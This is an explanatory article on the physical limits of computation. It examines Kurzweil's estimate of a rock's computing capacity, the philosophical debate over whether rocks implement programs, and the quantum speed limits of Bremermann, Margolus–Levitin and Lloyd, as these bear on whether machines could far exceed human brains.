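# Physical limits of computation and the case that machine intelligence could far exceed human brains

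## The argument in outline and the quantities it uses

The physical limits of computation are bounds that the laws of nature place on every computer, whatever its design. They concern how fast a given amount of matter can process information, how much information it can hold and how much heat it must give off as it works. Physicists and computer scientists have studied these bounds since the middle of the twentieth century. The bound on speed lies enormously far above anything that present machines do, and above every common estimate of what a human brain does. Several writers have concluded from this gap that machines could come to think far beyond the human level. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, put the case to a wide public in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He estimated that the particles in a one-kilogram rock go through about 10^42 calculations per second,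 against some 10^16 for a human brain. (10^42 is a 1 followed by 42 zeros. Each step in the exponent is a factor of ten, which scientists call an order of magnitude.)

The inference starts in physics, passes through neuroscience and engineering, and ends with a claim about minds. The philosopher David Chalmers recommends writing out speculative arguments of this kind as premises and a conclusion. A reader can then see, as Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, points out, exactly what an opponent has to deny and what the denial costs. Written out in that way, the argument has five premises:

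1. Physics permits a kilogram of matter to perform some very large number of operations per second. Call this number X.
2. A human brain performs a far smaller number, Y.
3. Engineers can organise matter so that it reaches a useful share of X.
4. Engineers can supply the energy and the cooling that such a machine needs.
5. More computation, suitably programmed, yields more intelligence.

Conclusion: machine intelligence could far exceed the human brain.

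X and Y can be compared only if they count the same thing, and much of the dispute over premises 1 and 2 is about counting. Premise 3 is short but makes a substantial claim. The atoms in a stone change state all the time, but nobody can put a sum into a stone and read off the answer, so the premise has to assert that matter could be arranged differently to make a good part of that activity usable. Energy and cooling have a separate premise because a computer with a sound logical design can still overheat and melt.

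Premise 5 goes beyond physics. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate concepts, so in his usage a system that merely runs faster does not become more intelligent. Carlsmith (2020) is similarly cautious in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith argues that a certain amount of hardware is probably enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, but that the software may be very hard to create. The condition "suitably programmed" in premise 5 covers the difficulty of creating that software.

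The word "could" makes the conclusion a claim about what is possible, with no date given. "Intelligence" means what a system can do. For his own argument, Chalmers measures it by behaviour alone, which leaves open whether a machine that behaves intelligently is conscious.

### A strong and a modest version

In the strong version of the argument, "far exceed" means that a single machine performs at least 10^20 times the computation of a brain. Matching such a machine would take the populations of at least ten billion Earths, each with ten billion people. Kurzweil's figures of 10^42 for the machine and 10^16 for the brain meet this threshold, since their ratio is 10^26.

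The modest version is only that machines can go well past the brain, perhaps by a factor of a thousand or a million, and it doesn't require an estimate of where they would stop. Chalmers takes this position when he writes that human processing is unlikely to be even close to the limits of what is physically possible. More recently, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, think artificial intelligence is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least when many AI systems work together. They point to things people can do with a program but not with a brain: copy it exactly, run it faster on better hardware, or let thousands of instances share what each has learned. These reasons depend little on the ultimate limits of matter.

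The strong version is much easier to refute than the modest one. Let f be the share of X that a real machine can use, so that the machine performs fX/Y times as much computation as a brain. On Kurzweil's figures X/Y is 10^26, and the strong version fails if f is below one in a million. The modest version can hold at a much smaller f, since even at 10^-23 the machine would perform a thousand times as much computation as a brain. A critic of premise 3 who showed that Kurzweil was too generous by fifteen orders of magnitude would therefore have refuted the strong version but hardly weakened the modest one.

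The modest version of the argument also does not depend on how much a single kilogram of matter can compute. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) contrasts with the megawatt-hours used to train a large AI model. Genewein and colleagues mention gigawatt-scale investment in AI infrastructure, and one gigawatt would power fifty million brains. A one-gigawatt machine could do a millionth as much computation per watt as a brain and still do fifty times as much in total as one brain.

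Both versions need premise 5, but one needs a stronger form of it than the other. Genewein and colleagues consider the possibility that each equal step in capability requires exponentially more computation. If every step requires ten times as much computation as the last, 10^20 times the computation of a brain allows twenty steps. That may be a large gain, but it is far from a mind 10^20 times greater than a human one, and that phrase may not have a meaning.

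### Bits, operations and FLOPs

A bit is the smallest unit of information, a choice between two values written as 0 and 1. Any physical thing with two states that an instrument can tell apart can hold one bit, such as a spot on a punch card or the magnetism of a tiny strip of metal. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible states, so ten bits have 1,024 and m bits have 2^m.

An operation is one elementary change of a computer's state, such as flipping a bit from 0 to 1. Authors disagree about which changes to count, and the choice can affect an estimate more than any measurement does. In *Natural Intelligence* (2025), Seth Lloyd and Michele Reilly of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimate that the human brain performs about 10^19 operations per second if an operation is the release or binding of one molecule of a neurotransmitter, the chemical that carries signals between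 nerve cells. If the firing of a whole nerve cell or of a synapse (a junction between cells) counts as one operation, they get between 10^15 and 10^18. Counting only the information in the trains of pulses that nerve cells send gives a few times 10^12. These estimates differ by more than six orders of magnitude, so a number of operations per second means little without a definition of the operation being counted.

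A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, typically an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. It is a larger unit than a bit flip because a computer carries out each FLOP as a series of much simpler logical steps. FLOP/s, or FLOPs per second, measures speed, and FLOP/J, or FLOPs per joule, measures energy efficiency. Kurzweil measures rocks, brains and computers in calculations per second (cps), a unit of his own that has no exact conversion into FLOPs or bit flips.

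None of these units fully measures what a computer can do. Carlsmith warns that a computer also needs enough memory and must move data fast enough, or the parts that do the arithmetic will sit idle. A machine that matches the brain in FLOP/s may therefore fail to match it in practice.

### Energy, power, entropy and temperature

Energy is the capacity to do work, and one joule is about the energy needed to lift a small apple by one metre. Power is the rate at which energy flows. One watt is one joule per second, so a brain running at 20 watts uses about 1.7 million joules in a day. Multiplying a chip's efficiency by its power gives its speed, so a chip that performed 10^12 FLOP per joule and drew 500 watts would run at 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

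Energy has two roles in the argument. The quantum limit on speed, which bears on premise 1, depends on the energy that a computer contains while it works, which it can in principle keep. The thermodynamic limit, which bears on premise 4, concerns the energy that a computer gives off as heat. Someone has to keep replacing that energy and removing the heat. Physicists call the part of a system's energy that can do work its free energy. A body in equilibrium with its surroundings, such as a stone left overnight in still air, has no free energy, however much energy it contains.

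Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in, given what an outside observer knows about it. A gas that has spread through a room has more entropy than the same gas in a bottle because its molecules can be in more places. Since entropy counts possible states on a logarithmic scale, physicists can express it in bits, and a body's maximum entropy is also the most information it can store.

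Temperature reflects how vigorously the atoms of a body jostle one another. It also determines how much heat a machine has to release into its surroundings to raise their entropy by one bit, and hotter surroundings require more heat. Physicists measure temperature in kelvins from absolute zero, and room temperature is about 300 kelvins.

### Limits of physics and limits of engineering

A limit of physics, such as the speed of light, follows from laws that hold for every device, including devices nobody has invented yet. A limit of engineering comes from a particular material, process or budget, and it changes when that material, process or budget improves. The same distinction applies to trends. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Lloyd describes Moore's law, the doubling of computing power about every two years, as a law of human ingenuity rather than of nature, and sees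 no particular reason why it should continue.

In practice people often mistake one kind of limit for the other. Igor Markov, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, collected examples in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014). In one, the way light spreads as it passes through a lens seemed to stop chipmakers from printing details much smaller than about 70 nanometres with their standard lasers, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres. They got round this with asymmetric lighting and by distorting the masks (the stencils for the circuit) so that they blurred into the right shape. The same lasers were later used to make the 14-nanometre generation of chips. This was possible without breaking the law of optics because the apparent limit also depended on an unstated assumption that the mask had to look like the circuit.

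Markov also gives examples of forecasts that were too optimistic. The semiconductor industry's road map once predicted that a generation of processors would run at 10 gigahertz, or ten billion cycles per second, but they ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz. He blames forecasters for assuming technical solutions long before anyone had developed them and for overlooking important limits.

The five premises need both kinds of knowledge. Physics can refute premises 3 and 4 by showing that some machine would break a physical law, but it cannot establish them, because a machine can be physically possible without anyone knowing how to build it. Lloyd says there is no guarantee that anyone will ever reach the limits he describes. A limit can also be too remote to constrain any machine that people are likely to build. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* describes limits on the scale of the minimum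 heat per erased bit as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

### What the limits have been good for

Writers have used physical limits for opposite purposes. Hans Bremermann, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to show what brute force cannot do. Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, conjectured that no system, living or artificial, can process more than about 2 × 10^47 bits per second for each gram of its mass. He called this a small number. Chess allows about 10^120 sequences of moves, but by his limit a computer with the mass of the Earth, running for the Earth's whole age, could process only about 10^93 bits. He concluded that speed alone would not resolve the difficulties researchers then had with pattern recognition and theorem proving.

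In 2000, Lloyd asked what the best possible computer would be like. Since nobody can know the technologies of the distant future, he reasoned from constants of nature such as the speed of light. He imagined an "ultimate laptop" of one kilogram and one litre that runs at the physical limits, performing about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. Bremermann would have read this number as a warning about search, but five years later Kurzweil used it to measure how much room computing had left to grow. He combined it with the historical growth of computing power, expected technology to come very close to the ultimate limits, and forecast that the Singularity, his term for a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability, would come in 2045.

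More recent authors use the limits mainly as an upper bound. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher labels a rough research note, examines how far an intelligence explosion could run, with AI systems designing better AI systems, which then design better ones. It estimates the room for improvement in software, in chip technology (about six orders of magnitude without reversible computing) and in the number of chips that industry can make and power. Genewein and colleagues list physical limits among the reasons even a superintelligent machine would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. They add that such limits make it no easier to predict whether the machine could perform a particular feat, such as simulating a full human brain.

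## Kurzweil's estimate for a rock, and whether a rock computes

Kurzweil's figure of 10^42 calculations per second comes from "How Smart Is a Rock?", a passage of a few paragraphs in chapter 3 of *The Singularity Is Near*. Just before it, he argues that reversible computing could in principle let a computer run without using up energy. He then offers the rock as a familiar object that has a lot of internal activity but needs no power supply and gives off no noticeable heat. He leaves some of the numbers unexplained, but the calculation is simple enough to reconstruct and check.

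### From atoms to calculations per second

Kurzweil starts from about 10^25 atoms in a kilogram of matter, which is right for ordinary stone. For example, 60 grams of quartz contain 6 × 10^23 units of silicon dioxide with three atoms each, so a kilogram has about 3 × 10^25 atoms. The atoms vibrate, share electrons with their neighbours, change their spins (a magnetic property of particles) and generate fast-moving electromagnetic fields. Kurzweil counts all this activity as computation, "even if not very meaningfully organized".

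He then estimates that the state of the rock at any moment represents 10^27 bits or more, which is about a hundred bits per atom. As evidence that an atom can hold more than one bit, he cites an experiment at the University of Oklahoma, where researchers stored 1,024 bits in the magnetic interactions among the protons of a molecule with 19 hydrogen atoms, or about 54 bits per hydrogen atom. Later in the chapter he contradicts his estimate by describing the same 10^27 bits as one bit per atom, which would give only 10^25 bits.

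Entropy provides a check on this step. Quartz at room temperature has an entropy of about 41.5 joules per kelvin for every 60 grams, according to chemical tables. That is roughly 7 × 10^25 bits per kilogram, or two to three bits per atom, so Kurzweil's figure is about fourteen times too high for an ordinary stone. Matter with more energy could hold more bits.

The last number is the rate at which the bits change, which Kurzweil puts at 10^15 or more changes per bit per second, counting only electromagnetic interactions. He gives no derivation. This rate is close to the frequency of visible and ultraviolet light, which is about as fast as an atom's outer electrons can respond. Whole atoms in a solid vibrate about a hundred times more slowly, and these vibrations account for most of a stone's entropy. In effect, Kurzweil applies the electrons' rate to every bit in the rock.

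Multiplying 10^27 bits by 10^15 changes per second gives 10^42 changes per second, which Kurzweil treats as 10^42 cps. The lower values, 7 × 10^25 bits changing 10^13 times per second, give about 10^39. A thousandfold reduction would barely weaken the argument, because a machine at 10^39 cps would still be 10^23 times as fast as a brain at 10^16 cps. The quantum limit on speed allows a firmer check of the estimate.

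### Two comparisons with human brains

Kurzweil does not claim that the rock is a useful computer as it is, because its atoms have an effectively random structure. He writes that if engineers arranged the same particles for a purpose, they would have a computer that runs cool and is about ten trillion times as powerful as all human brains on Earth. The book's *Epilogue*, however, puts a one-kilogram "cold" computer of the same speed at 10^16 times as powerful, a figure a thousand times higher.

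The difference comes entirely from the number he uses for the brain. He thinks a computer would need about 10^16 cps to do the same job as the brain's various regions, and about 10^19 cps to simulate the individual nerve cells with all the complex interactions inside them. Ten billion people at 10^19 cps make 10^29 cps, and 10^42 divided by 10^29 is 10^13, or ten trillion. Ten billion people at 10^16 cps make 10^26 cps, which gives 10^16. The higher estimate is the cautious choice here, since a more powerful brain leaves the machine with a smaller lead. (Other researchers' estimates for the brain range more widely than Kurzweil's two.)

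Both comparisons are between unlike quantities. The rock's 10^42 is the number of bit changes, usable or not, while the brain's 10^16 is the number of calculations a computer would need to reproduce what the brain achieves. The atoms in a kilogram of brain are as active as those in a kilogram of rock, and Kurzweil credits both with 10^42 cps. The ratio of 10^26 is a claim about how much of that activity a better design could use, which is the subject of premise 3.

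A calculation, like a FLOP, is also a larger unit than a bit change. If one of the brain's calculations corresponds to ten thousand bit changes, the ratio falls from 10^26 to 10^22.

### How much of the activity is useful

Kurzweil distinguishes useful activity from activity in general and proposes a way to measure the difference. He defines an object's computational efficiency as the share of its computation that is useful, and its memory efficiency as the share of its memory that is useful. He built on the work of Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology theorist who in 1984 rated systems on a logarithmic scale by their computation per unit of mass. The scale runs from −70 to 50, with the Cray-1 supercomputer at 9 and the human brain at 13. A very fast machine running a trivial program would score well on it, so Kurzweil wanted a measure that accounted for usefulness.

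A stone scores low on Kurzweil's measure. Its surface might hold a thousand bits, which he calls perhaps arbitrary but generous. Dropping it from a known height is also a calculation of a sort, since it shows how long an object takes to fall that far. He rates this at perhaps 1 cps, which is 10^-42 of the activity inside the stone.

For the brain, Kurzweil adds what he calls the equivalence principle. If a simple method and a laborious one give the same results, he counts the laborious one as doing only as much computation as the simple one needs. He therefore credits the brain with 10^16 cps rather than 10^19. Likewise, he credits it with 10^13 bits of usable knowledge, although he thinks its connections might physically store 10^18.

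| Object of about one kilogram | Useful memory | Memory efficiency | Useful computation | Computational efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stone | 10^3 bits | 10^-24 | 1 cps | 10^-42 |
| Human brain | 10^13 bits | 10^-14 | 10^16 cps | 10^-26 |
| Ideal cold computer | 10^27 bits | 1 | 10^42 cps | 1 |

Kurzweil concludes that the brain is closer in computation to the stone than to the ideal computer, because it is sixteen orders of magnitude above the stone and twenty-six below the ideal computer. His "computational efficiency" is f, the share of X that a system can use. By his figures, f is 10^-26 for the brain.

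The equivalence principle is reasonable, but it makes the measure depend on the best known algorithm. If programmers found a way to reproduce the brain's function with 10^14 cps, the brain's calculated efficiency would drop a hundredfold even though the brain hadn't changed. Kurzweil also fails to apply the principle to the machine. He assumes that the ideal computer is fully efficient, as if every bit change inside it belonged to the most economical program for its task. Much of the activity in real computers goes to moving data, keeping time and checking for errors, and their programs are rarely the shortest possible.

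### The range from 10^42 to 10^50, and its caveats

Kurzweil takes the top of his range from Lloyd's ultimate laptop, which would perform 5 × 10^50 operations per second. He expects engineers to reach between 10^42 and 10^50 cps per kilogram if they use reversible computing, keep error rates low and accept a reasonable amount of waste heat. He describes no machine that would do this and says that the technical issues are beyond the scope of his chapter. He argues instead that a civilisation with 10^42 cps in every kilogram would have enough intelligence to work out how to reach 10^43, then 10^44, and so on until it came very close to the limit.

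This argument assumes that each gain in computing is large enough to solve the next engineering problem, however much harder that problem is than the last. It also starts at 10^42 cps and doesn't explain how computers would achieve the much larger increase needed to reach that point. Kurzweil puts a personal computer in 2005 at a little over 10^9 cps, about 33 orders of magnitude less.

Kurzweil names several obstacles. Copying an answer out of the computer and correcting errors both release heat, and random thermal and quantum effects make some errors unavoidable. He reasons that if one operation in 10^10 goes wrong, reversible computing can cut the energy requirement by a factor of 10^10 but cannot eliminate it. Making particles oscillate faster to gain speed also produces more errors. The ultimate laptop would also turn its whole mass into energy, which Kurzweil compares to a thermonuclear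 explosion that would require "some careful packaging". He finds it difficult to imagine technologies that reach Lloyd's limits, and he notes that experimenters have stored fifty bits per atom only on a small number of atoms. He also says that hardware alone would not produce intelligence.

But Kurzweil does not treat these limits as final. They assume that the working parts are atoms, and he speculates about computing with subatomic particles at a thousandth of that scale or less. In an exchange printed in the same chapter, Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* laid the foundations of nanotechnology, says he is pessimistic about this. He points out that the known stable particles cannot form such small structures without the enormous pressure inside a collapsed star, and that even there they would form a featureless solid, like a very dense metal. Kurzweil says his forecasts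 do not depend on subatomic computing.

Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeps the date of 2045 for the Singularity and expects exponential growth in computing to continue after transistors reach their physical limits. The ultimate limits of matter are still relevant to the last of the book's six epochs, in which intelligence spreads through the universe and turns ordinary matter into "computronium", his word for matter organised to compute as densely as possible. For the Singularity itself, however, he now predicts that people will gain millions of times the computing power of their biological brains. A million times 10^16 cps is 10^22 cps, twenty orders of magnitude below the figure for the rock, so this forecast depends only on the modest version of the argument.

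The 2024 book also revises his estimate of the brain's capacity, but such changes matter little to the rock comparison. A hundredfold revision in either direction would still leave the cold computer with between 10^24 and 10^28 times the capacity of a single brain.

Kurzweil's timetable for reaching 10^42 cps is more open to doubt. In 2005 he expected a thousand dollars to buy that much computation by 2080. Starting from 10^9 cps, that takes about 110 doublings in 75 years, or one every eight months. By his own count in the new book, a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, which is one doubling every sixteen months over roughly eighteen years. To meet the 2080 date, the doublings would have to come faster, as Kurzweil has always expected.

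### Putnam's proof that a rock runs every program

Kurzweil treats the activity inside a rock as computation that nobody has organised yet. Some philosophers have gone further and argued that a rock already runs programs, in order to challenge the idea that computation is the basis of the mind. Hilary Putnam, in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), offered a proof that every ordinary object runs every program of a certain simple kind. If running the right program were enough to have a mind, a rock would then have one too. The philosopher Shagrir describes the consequence as a rock and a human having the same functional organisation.

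Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, analyzes Putnam's proof. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a finite set of states and a rule that determines which state follows which. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B. He considers any object, such as a rock, from 12:00 to 12:07. Outside radiation and gravity keep altering the rock slightly, so its exact physical condition never repeats, and each minute has its own set of conditions. Putnam labels these sets s1 to s7, then defines A as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and B as "s2 or s4 or s6". Under this definition the rock goes through the states A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the automaton should. The same method works for any other automaton of this kind, with a different grouping of the minutes.

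John Searle reached a similar conclusion by a less formal argument. In his best-known example, the wall behind him is running WordStar, a 1980s word-processing program, because some pattern of movement among its many molecules must match the program. He inferred that an object computes only relative to an observer who chooses to describe it that way, and that computation is not a physical property of the object.

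If Putnam and Searle are right, a rock already runs every program that the ideal cold computer could run. Engineers would gain nothing by rearranging its atoms, and Kurzweil's figure of 10^42 would be pointless. Counting an object's computations therefore requires a rule for deciding which descriptions of it are genuine.

### Chalmers on what the rock would have done

Chalmers finds such a rule in the meaning of a program. An automaton's rules specify what would happen in various circumstances. For example, if the machine were in state A, it would go to state B, however it got to A. Putnam's rock does not satisfy these rules. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock would have entered some physical condition that Putnam had not assigned to either letter, and the pattern would have broken. A typical program also has many rules that a particular run never uses, and Putnam's method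 gives these no physical counterpart. His method matches only a program's trace, which is the list of states in a single run, and many different programs can produce the same trace.

Chalmers goes on to show that this reply needs more work. He considers objects with two parts: a clock, which moves reliably through a long series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Marks on a rock can serve as a dial, and Chalmers thinks most objects contain some sort of clock. He proves that any object with both parts satisfies all the "if" statements for every automaton that takes no input. He concludes that automata without input are too simple to matter, because each can only follow a fixed course, like a wind-up toy.

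Allowing inputs rules out most of the false cases but leaves some strange ones. Chalmers imagines one machine that answers 0 to every number and another that laboriously works out whether the number is prime and then answers 0 regardless. If someone adds a dial and a record of past inputs to the first machine, it formally runs the second machine's program as well. (Kurzweil's equivalence principle would give the two machines the same tiny amount of credit.)

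Chalmers's final definition requires the state of the system to consist of many separate components, each in its own region of the object and each responding to the others as the program prescribes. An object could still meet this definition without really running the program, but only if every component kept a full record of what all of them had done before. With three components, such an object would triple in size at every step, and after a hundred steps it would be about 5 × 10^47 times as large as at the start. Chalmers admits that it is unsatisfying for the definition to include even these impossibly large objects. He also suspects that the definition is too strict in another way, since ordinary computers often move data from one region of memory to another.

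By this standard Searle's wall almost certainly does not run WordStar, because it lacks the necessary causal organisation. An object can run more than one program at once, as computers regularly do. An observer can choose which of them to describe, but whether the object runs a particular program is a matter of fact.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, responds by defending a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited period every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as one run of a program. How much this matters depends on what computation is supposed to explain. If running a program is supposed to produce consciousness, it is fair to ask how transitions that never take place could affect the experience. Chalmers acknowledges that the philosopher Tim Maudlin had raised this problem in 1989. The case for superhuman machines is about what a system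 can do, and that depends on the transitions a given run doesn't use. A chess program that could only replay the moves of one past game would be useless as soon as its opponent played a different move.

### Aaronson on who does the calculating

A complementary test comes from computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory different problems require. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011), applies this theory to a version of the argument about a waterfall. Suppose the water at the top of the fall can be in any of n states, and each leads to a different state at the bottom. An observer can number the states so that the fall represents any reordering of the numbers from 1 to n, including one that might stand for a chess-playing program. Searle had used waterfalls and thermostats to argue that everything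 behaves intelligently under some description, and that "intelligent behaviour" in this sense is of no interest to psychology.

Aaronson asks how someone would use the waterfall to choose a move. The player would have to translate the board position into a state of the water at the top, then translate the state at the bottom back into a move. For any reasonable way of writing those states down, Aaronson thinks it overwhelmingly likely that the translation would have to solve the chess problem by itself. He conjectures that for any chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that takes similar time and memory.

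The conjecture is unproven, but complexity theorists have long faced the same difficulty. They often show that one problem is at least as hard as another by translating the second into the first. This shows nothing if the translating procedure could solve the second problem by itself, so they require a weaker procedure, such as one with very little memory. Aaronson recommends the same rule for claims that a physical process is equivalent to a computation.

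A defender of the waterfall might object that the choice of code is arbitrary. Aaronson replies that every computational problem assumes a way of writing down the question and the answer. Finding the prime factors of a number would be trivial if people always wrote numbers as lists of their prime factors, but nobody would count that as a discovery about factoring.

The rule also separates the two kinds of computation that Kurzweil attributes to a stone. Someone who drops it from five metres and times the fall with a stopwatch finds that it takes about one second. Measuring the height and the time doesn't require calculating how long the fall should take, so the stone has done a little real computation. But nobody could interpret the 10^42 changes among its atoms as the answer to a sum without having already worked out the sum.

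### Equilibrium and the starting state

Using a physical process as a computer also requires putting it into a chosen starting state. A rock in equilibrium has no free energy available for this. Its 7 × 10^25 bits of entropy have unknown values, so they are useless as memory until they are cleared. Clearing them means moving that entropy into the surroundings, which takes work and gives off at least as much heat as Landauer's limit requires.

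Even if someone could enter data into a body in equilibrium, the body would soon lose them, because equilibrium erases almost every accessible trace of a body's past. For example, if someone warms one end of a stone and waits for the temperature to even out, no thermometer will show which end was warmed. At equilibrium, microscopic processes also run backwards as often as forwards, so the atoms make no overall progress from input to output.

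This weakens Kurzweil's use of the rock as evidence that computing without energy or heat is feasible. A rock stays cool without doing any of the tasks for which a computer needs free energy, such as preparing its memory, correcting errors and delivering results. A cool computer may still be possible, but the case for it rests on the theory of reversible computing, and the rock adds very little support.

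The objection applies to a rock as found on a beach. Few rocks are in perfect equilibrium, and scratches on a stone can last for thousands of years, so its surface can store about a thousand bits. Engineers can also supply energy from outside, just as food supplies it to the brain. The lack of free energy therefore does not refute premise 3, but it adds to what premise 4 has to provide.

### Computation in a broad sense

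Lloyd defines "computation" so broadly that these objections do not apply. On his view, every physical system registers information by being in one state rather than another, and processes information whenever it changes state under the laws of physics. A rock therefore does compute, but it computes only its own future. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram goes further and, according to Kurzweil, regards the processes in a human brain as computationally equivalent to those in a turbulent fluid.

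Kurzweil is very sympathetic to this outlook but does not accept the equivalence. He replies that intelligent patterns come only from evolution or from engineers who copy what evolution has produced. He adds that even a device able to run any program cannot perform useful tasks without the right software. Chalmers and Aaronson reach a similar conclusion about rocks and waterfalls by a different argument.

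The broad sense of the word suits Lloyd's purpose, which is to find how many distinguishable states a piece of matter can have and how quickly it can pass from one to another. These quantities limit any computer that could be made from that matter. Kurzweil's 10^42 is an estimate of the same type. It is misleading only when a reader compares it with the brain's 10^16, which counts useful work, and concludes that a rock already outperforms a brain.

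Premise 3 concerns what engineers could do with a kilogram of matter, so the case for superhuman machines does not require a rock to compute more than a brain, or to compute at all in the narrower sense. No one in the dispute over rocks denies that some arrangements of matter compute. To do so, an arrangement needs separate parts that respond reliably to one another and to their inputs, a way to set the starting state and read the result, and a supply of free energy. Computer chips meet these conditions, and so does the brain, which on Kurzweil's figures puts 10^-26 of the activity of its atoms to useful work. The rock example does not show how many of the remaining twenty-six orders of magnitude a better arrangement could use.

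## How fast matter can compute: the limits of Bremermann, Margolus and Levitin, and Lloyd

Premise 1 needs a value for X, the largest number of operations per second that a kilogram of matter can perform. Kurzweil's 10^42 for a rock rests on rough guesses about what atoms do. Quantum mechanics permits a more general estimate, because it ties the speed at which any object can change to the energy the object contains, whatever the object consists of. The link between the two is Planck's constant, h, about 6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. Dividing an energy by h gives a number of changes per second, and h is so small that a single joule corresponds to more than 10^33 of them. (Many papers use ħ instead, which is h divided by 2π.)

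### Bremermann's limit

The limit that Hans Bremermann proposed in 1962, as part of his case against brute-force search, combines two well-known pieces of physics. Einstein's formula E = mc² gives the total energy in a mass m, which for one kilogram is 9.0 × 10^16 joules. The uncertainty principle relates energy to time, and Bremermann took it to mean that a system needs an energy of at least h/t to mark one bit within a time t. A mass m can then process at most mc²/h bits per second. For one kilogram:

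(8.99 × 10^16 J) / (6.63 × 10^-34 J s) ≈ 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second

The figure he published, 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram, is slightly higher than this.

The weak point in Bremermann's argument is his use of the uncertainty principle. Physicists often take the principle to mean that measuring an energy to a certain accuracy takes a certain time. Lloyd calls this a fallacy that Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm refuted. He also lists other criticisms of Bremermann's limit, including that many different states can have the same energy, so the energy of a signal does not determine how many bits it carries. The limit also applies to bits communicated, while a computer's speed depends on the steps it takes.

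His answer is nevertheless within a factor of four of the modern one. The only way to combine m, c and h into a rate is mc²/h, so a more careful argument from the same three quantities can change only the numerical factor.

### The Margolus–Levitin theorem

In quantum mechanics, two states of a system are called orthogonal if some measurement could tell them apart with certainty. A bit that flips from 0 to 1 moves to an orthogonal state. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin (1998) proved that a system whose average energy is E above its ground state (the state of lowest energy) needs a time of at least h/4E, or equivalently πħ/2E, to move to an orthogonal state. It can therefore make at most 4E/h such changes per second.

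A system with two energy levels, 0 and 2E, shows where the limit comes from. In quantum mechanics each level has a phase, which rotates like a clock hand at a rate equal to the level's energy divided by h. No measurement can detect the phase of a single level, so a system with one definite energy never observably changes. An equal superposition of both levels has an average energy of E, and it does change. The phase of the lower level stays fixed while the phase of the upper level makes 2E/h turns per second. After half a turn, at time h/4E, the two phases are opposite and the combined state is orthogonal to the initial one. Another half turn brings it back. If these two states represent 0 and 1, the system is a bit that flips at exactly the maximum rate.

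The proof shows that no other set of energy levels does better. Margolus and Levitin write the overlap between the starting state and the state at time t as a sum of these turning hands, each weighted by the share of its level. When the states are orthogonal, the real and imaginary parts of the overlap are both zero. The inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), which holds for x ≥ 0, implies that the real part is at least 1 − 4Et/h plus a multiple of the imaginary part. If both parts are zero, then 4Et/h ≥ 1, so t is at least h/4E.

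Physicists already had a similar theorem that used the spread of the energy, ΔE, instead of the average. But a system with a small chance of a very high energy can have a low average energy and an enormous spread, so the older theorem did not rule out an arbitrarily fast machine with very little energy. Margolus and Levitin ruled out such a machine with a limit that depends only on the average.

The maximum rate applies to a system that alternates between two states. For a long sequence of distinct states, Margolus and Levitin find a limit half as high, 2E/h. They use this lower limit to conclude that an additional joule can never speed up a computer by more than about 3 × 10^33 operations per second. Few systems reach the higher rate exactly. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies all those that do and finds that "faithful" states, which are states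 of uncertainty in which no possibility has zero probability, never can. A warm object in equilibrium is in such a state. These refinements make no difference to an estimate in powers of ten.

### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Lloyd extends the theorem from a single bit to a computer by treating each logic gate as a small system with its own share of the energy. He checks that the theorem covers logic operations as well as plain bit flips. A gate that flips one bit if two others are both 1 can operate at the same maximum rate, and such gates are enough to build any logical function. A gate with energy E₁ performs at most 4E₁/h operations per second, so the gates together perform at most 4E/h, where E is their total energy.

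Lloyd then supposes that a one-kilogram computer can use all its mass as energy for its gates. With E = mc², the limit is 4mc²/h (2mc²/πħ in his notation), or 5.43 × 10^50 operations per second, exactly four times Bremermann's limit. Kurzweil mistakenly gives the formula as πE/h instead of 4E/h, which would lower the result by about a fifth. Lloyd told Science News in *Going to digital extremes* that the limit applies whether the machine uses vacuum tubes, transistors or quarks.

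The maximum number of operations per second does not depend on how a designer divides a machine's energy among its gates. If a thousand gates replace one very fast gate and share its energy, each new gate runs at a thousandth of the speed, so together they perform as many operations per second as the original. Parallel processing is still useful for tasks that split into independent parts, and real chips gain a great deal from it because they are far below this limit.

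Lloyd gives two reasons why ordinary laptops are so much slower than the physical limit. Nearly all their energy is locked up in the mass of their particles, so it isn't used for computing. They also use billions of electrons to register one bit, which makes them reliable and possible to manufacture. In *HOW FAST, HOW SMALL, AND HOW POWERFUL?* (2001), a talk for the website Edge, he remarks that keeping the energy in that form could count as a safety feature.

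### Memory and temperature

A computer's energy limits its speed, and its maximum entropy limits its memory. To estimate the maximum entropy of a kilogram of matter in a litre, Lloyd uses a method from the cosmology of the early universe. He assumes that all the energy spreads out as freely as it can, which turns the matter into radiation, and counts the states that the radiation could be in. This gives an entropy of 2.04 × 10^8 joules per kelvin, or 2.13 × 10^31 bits. Ten thousand times as many kinds of particle would increase the entropy only tenfold.

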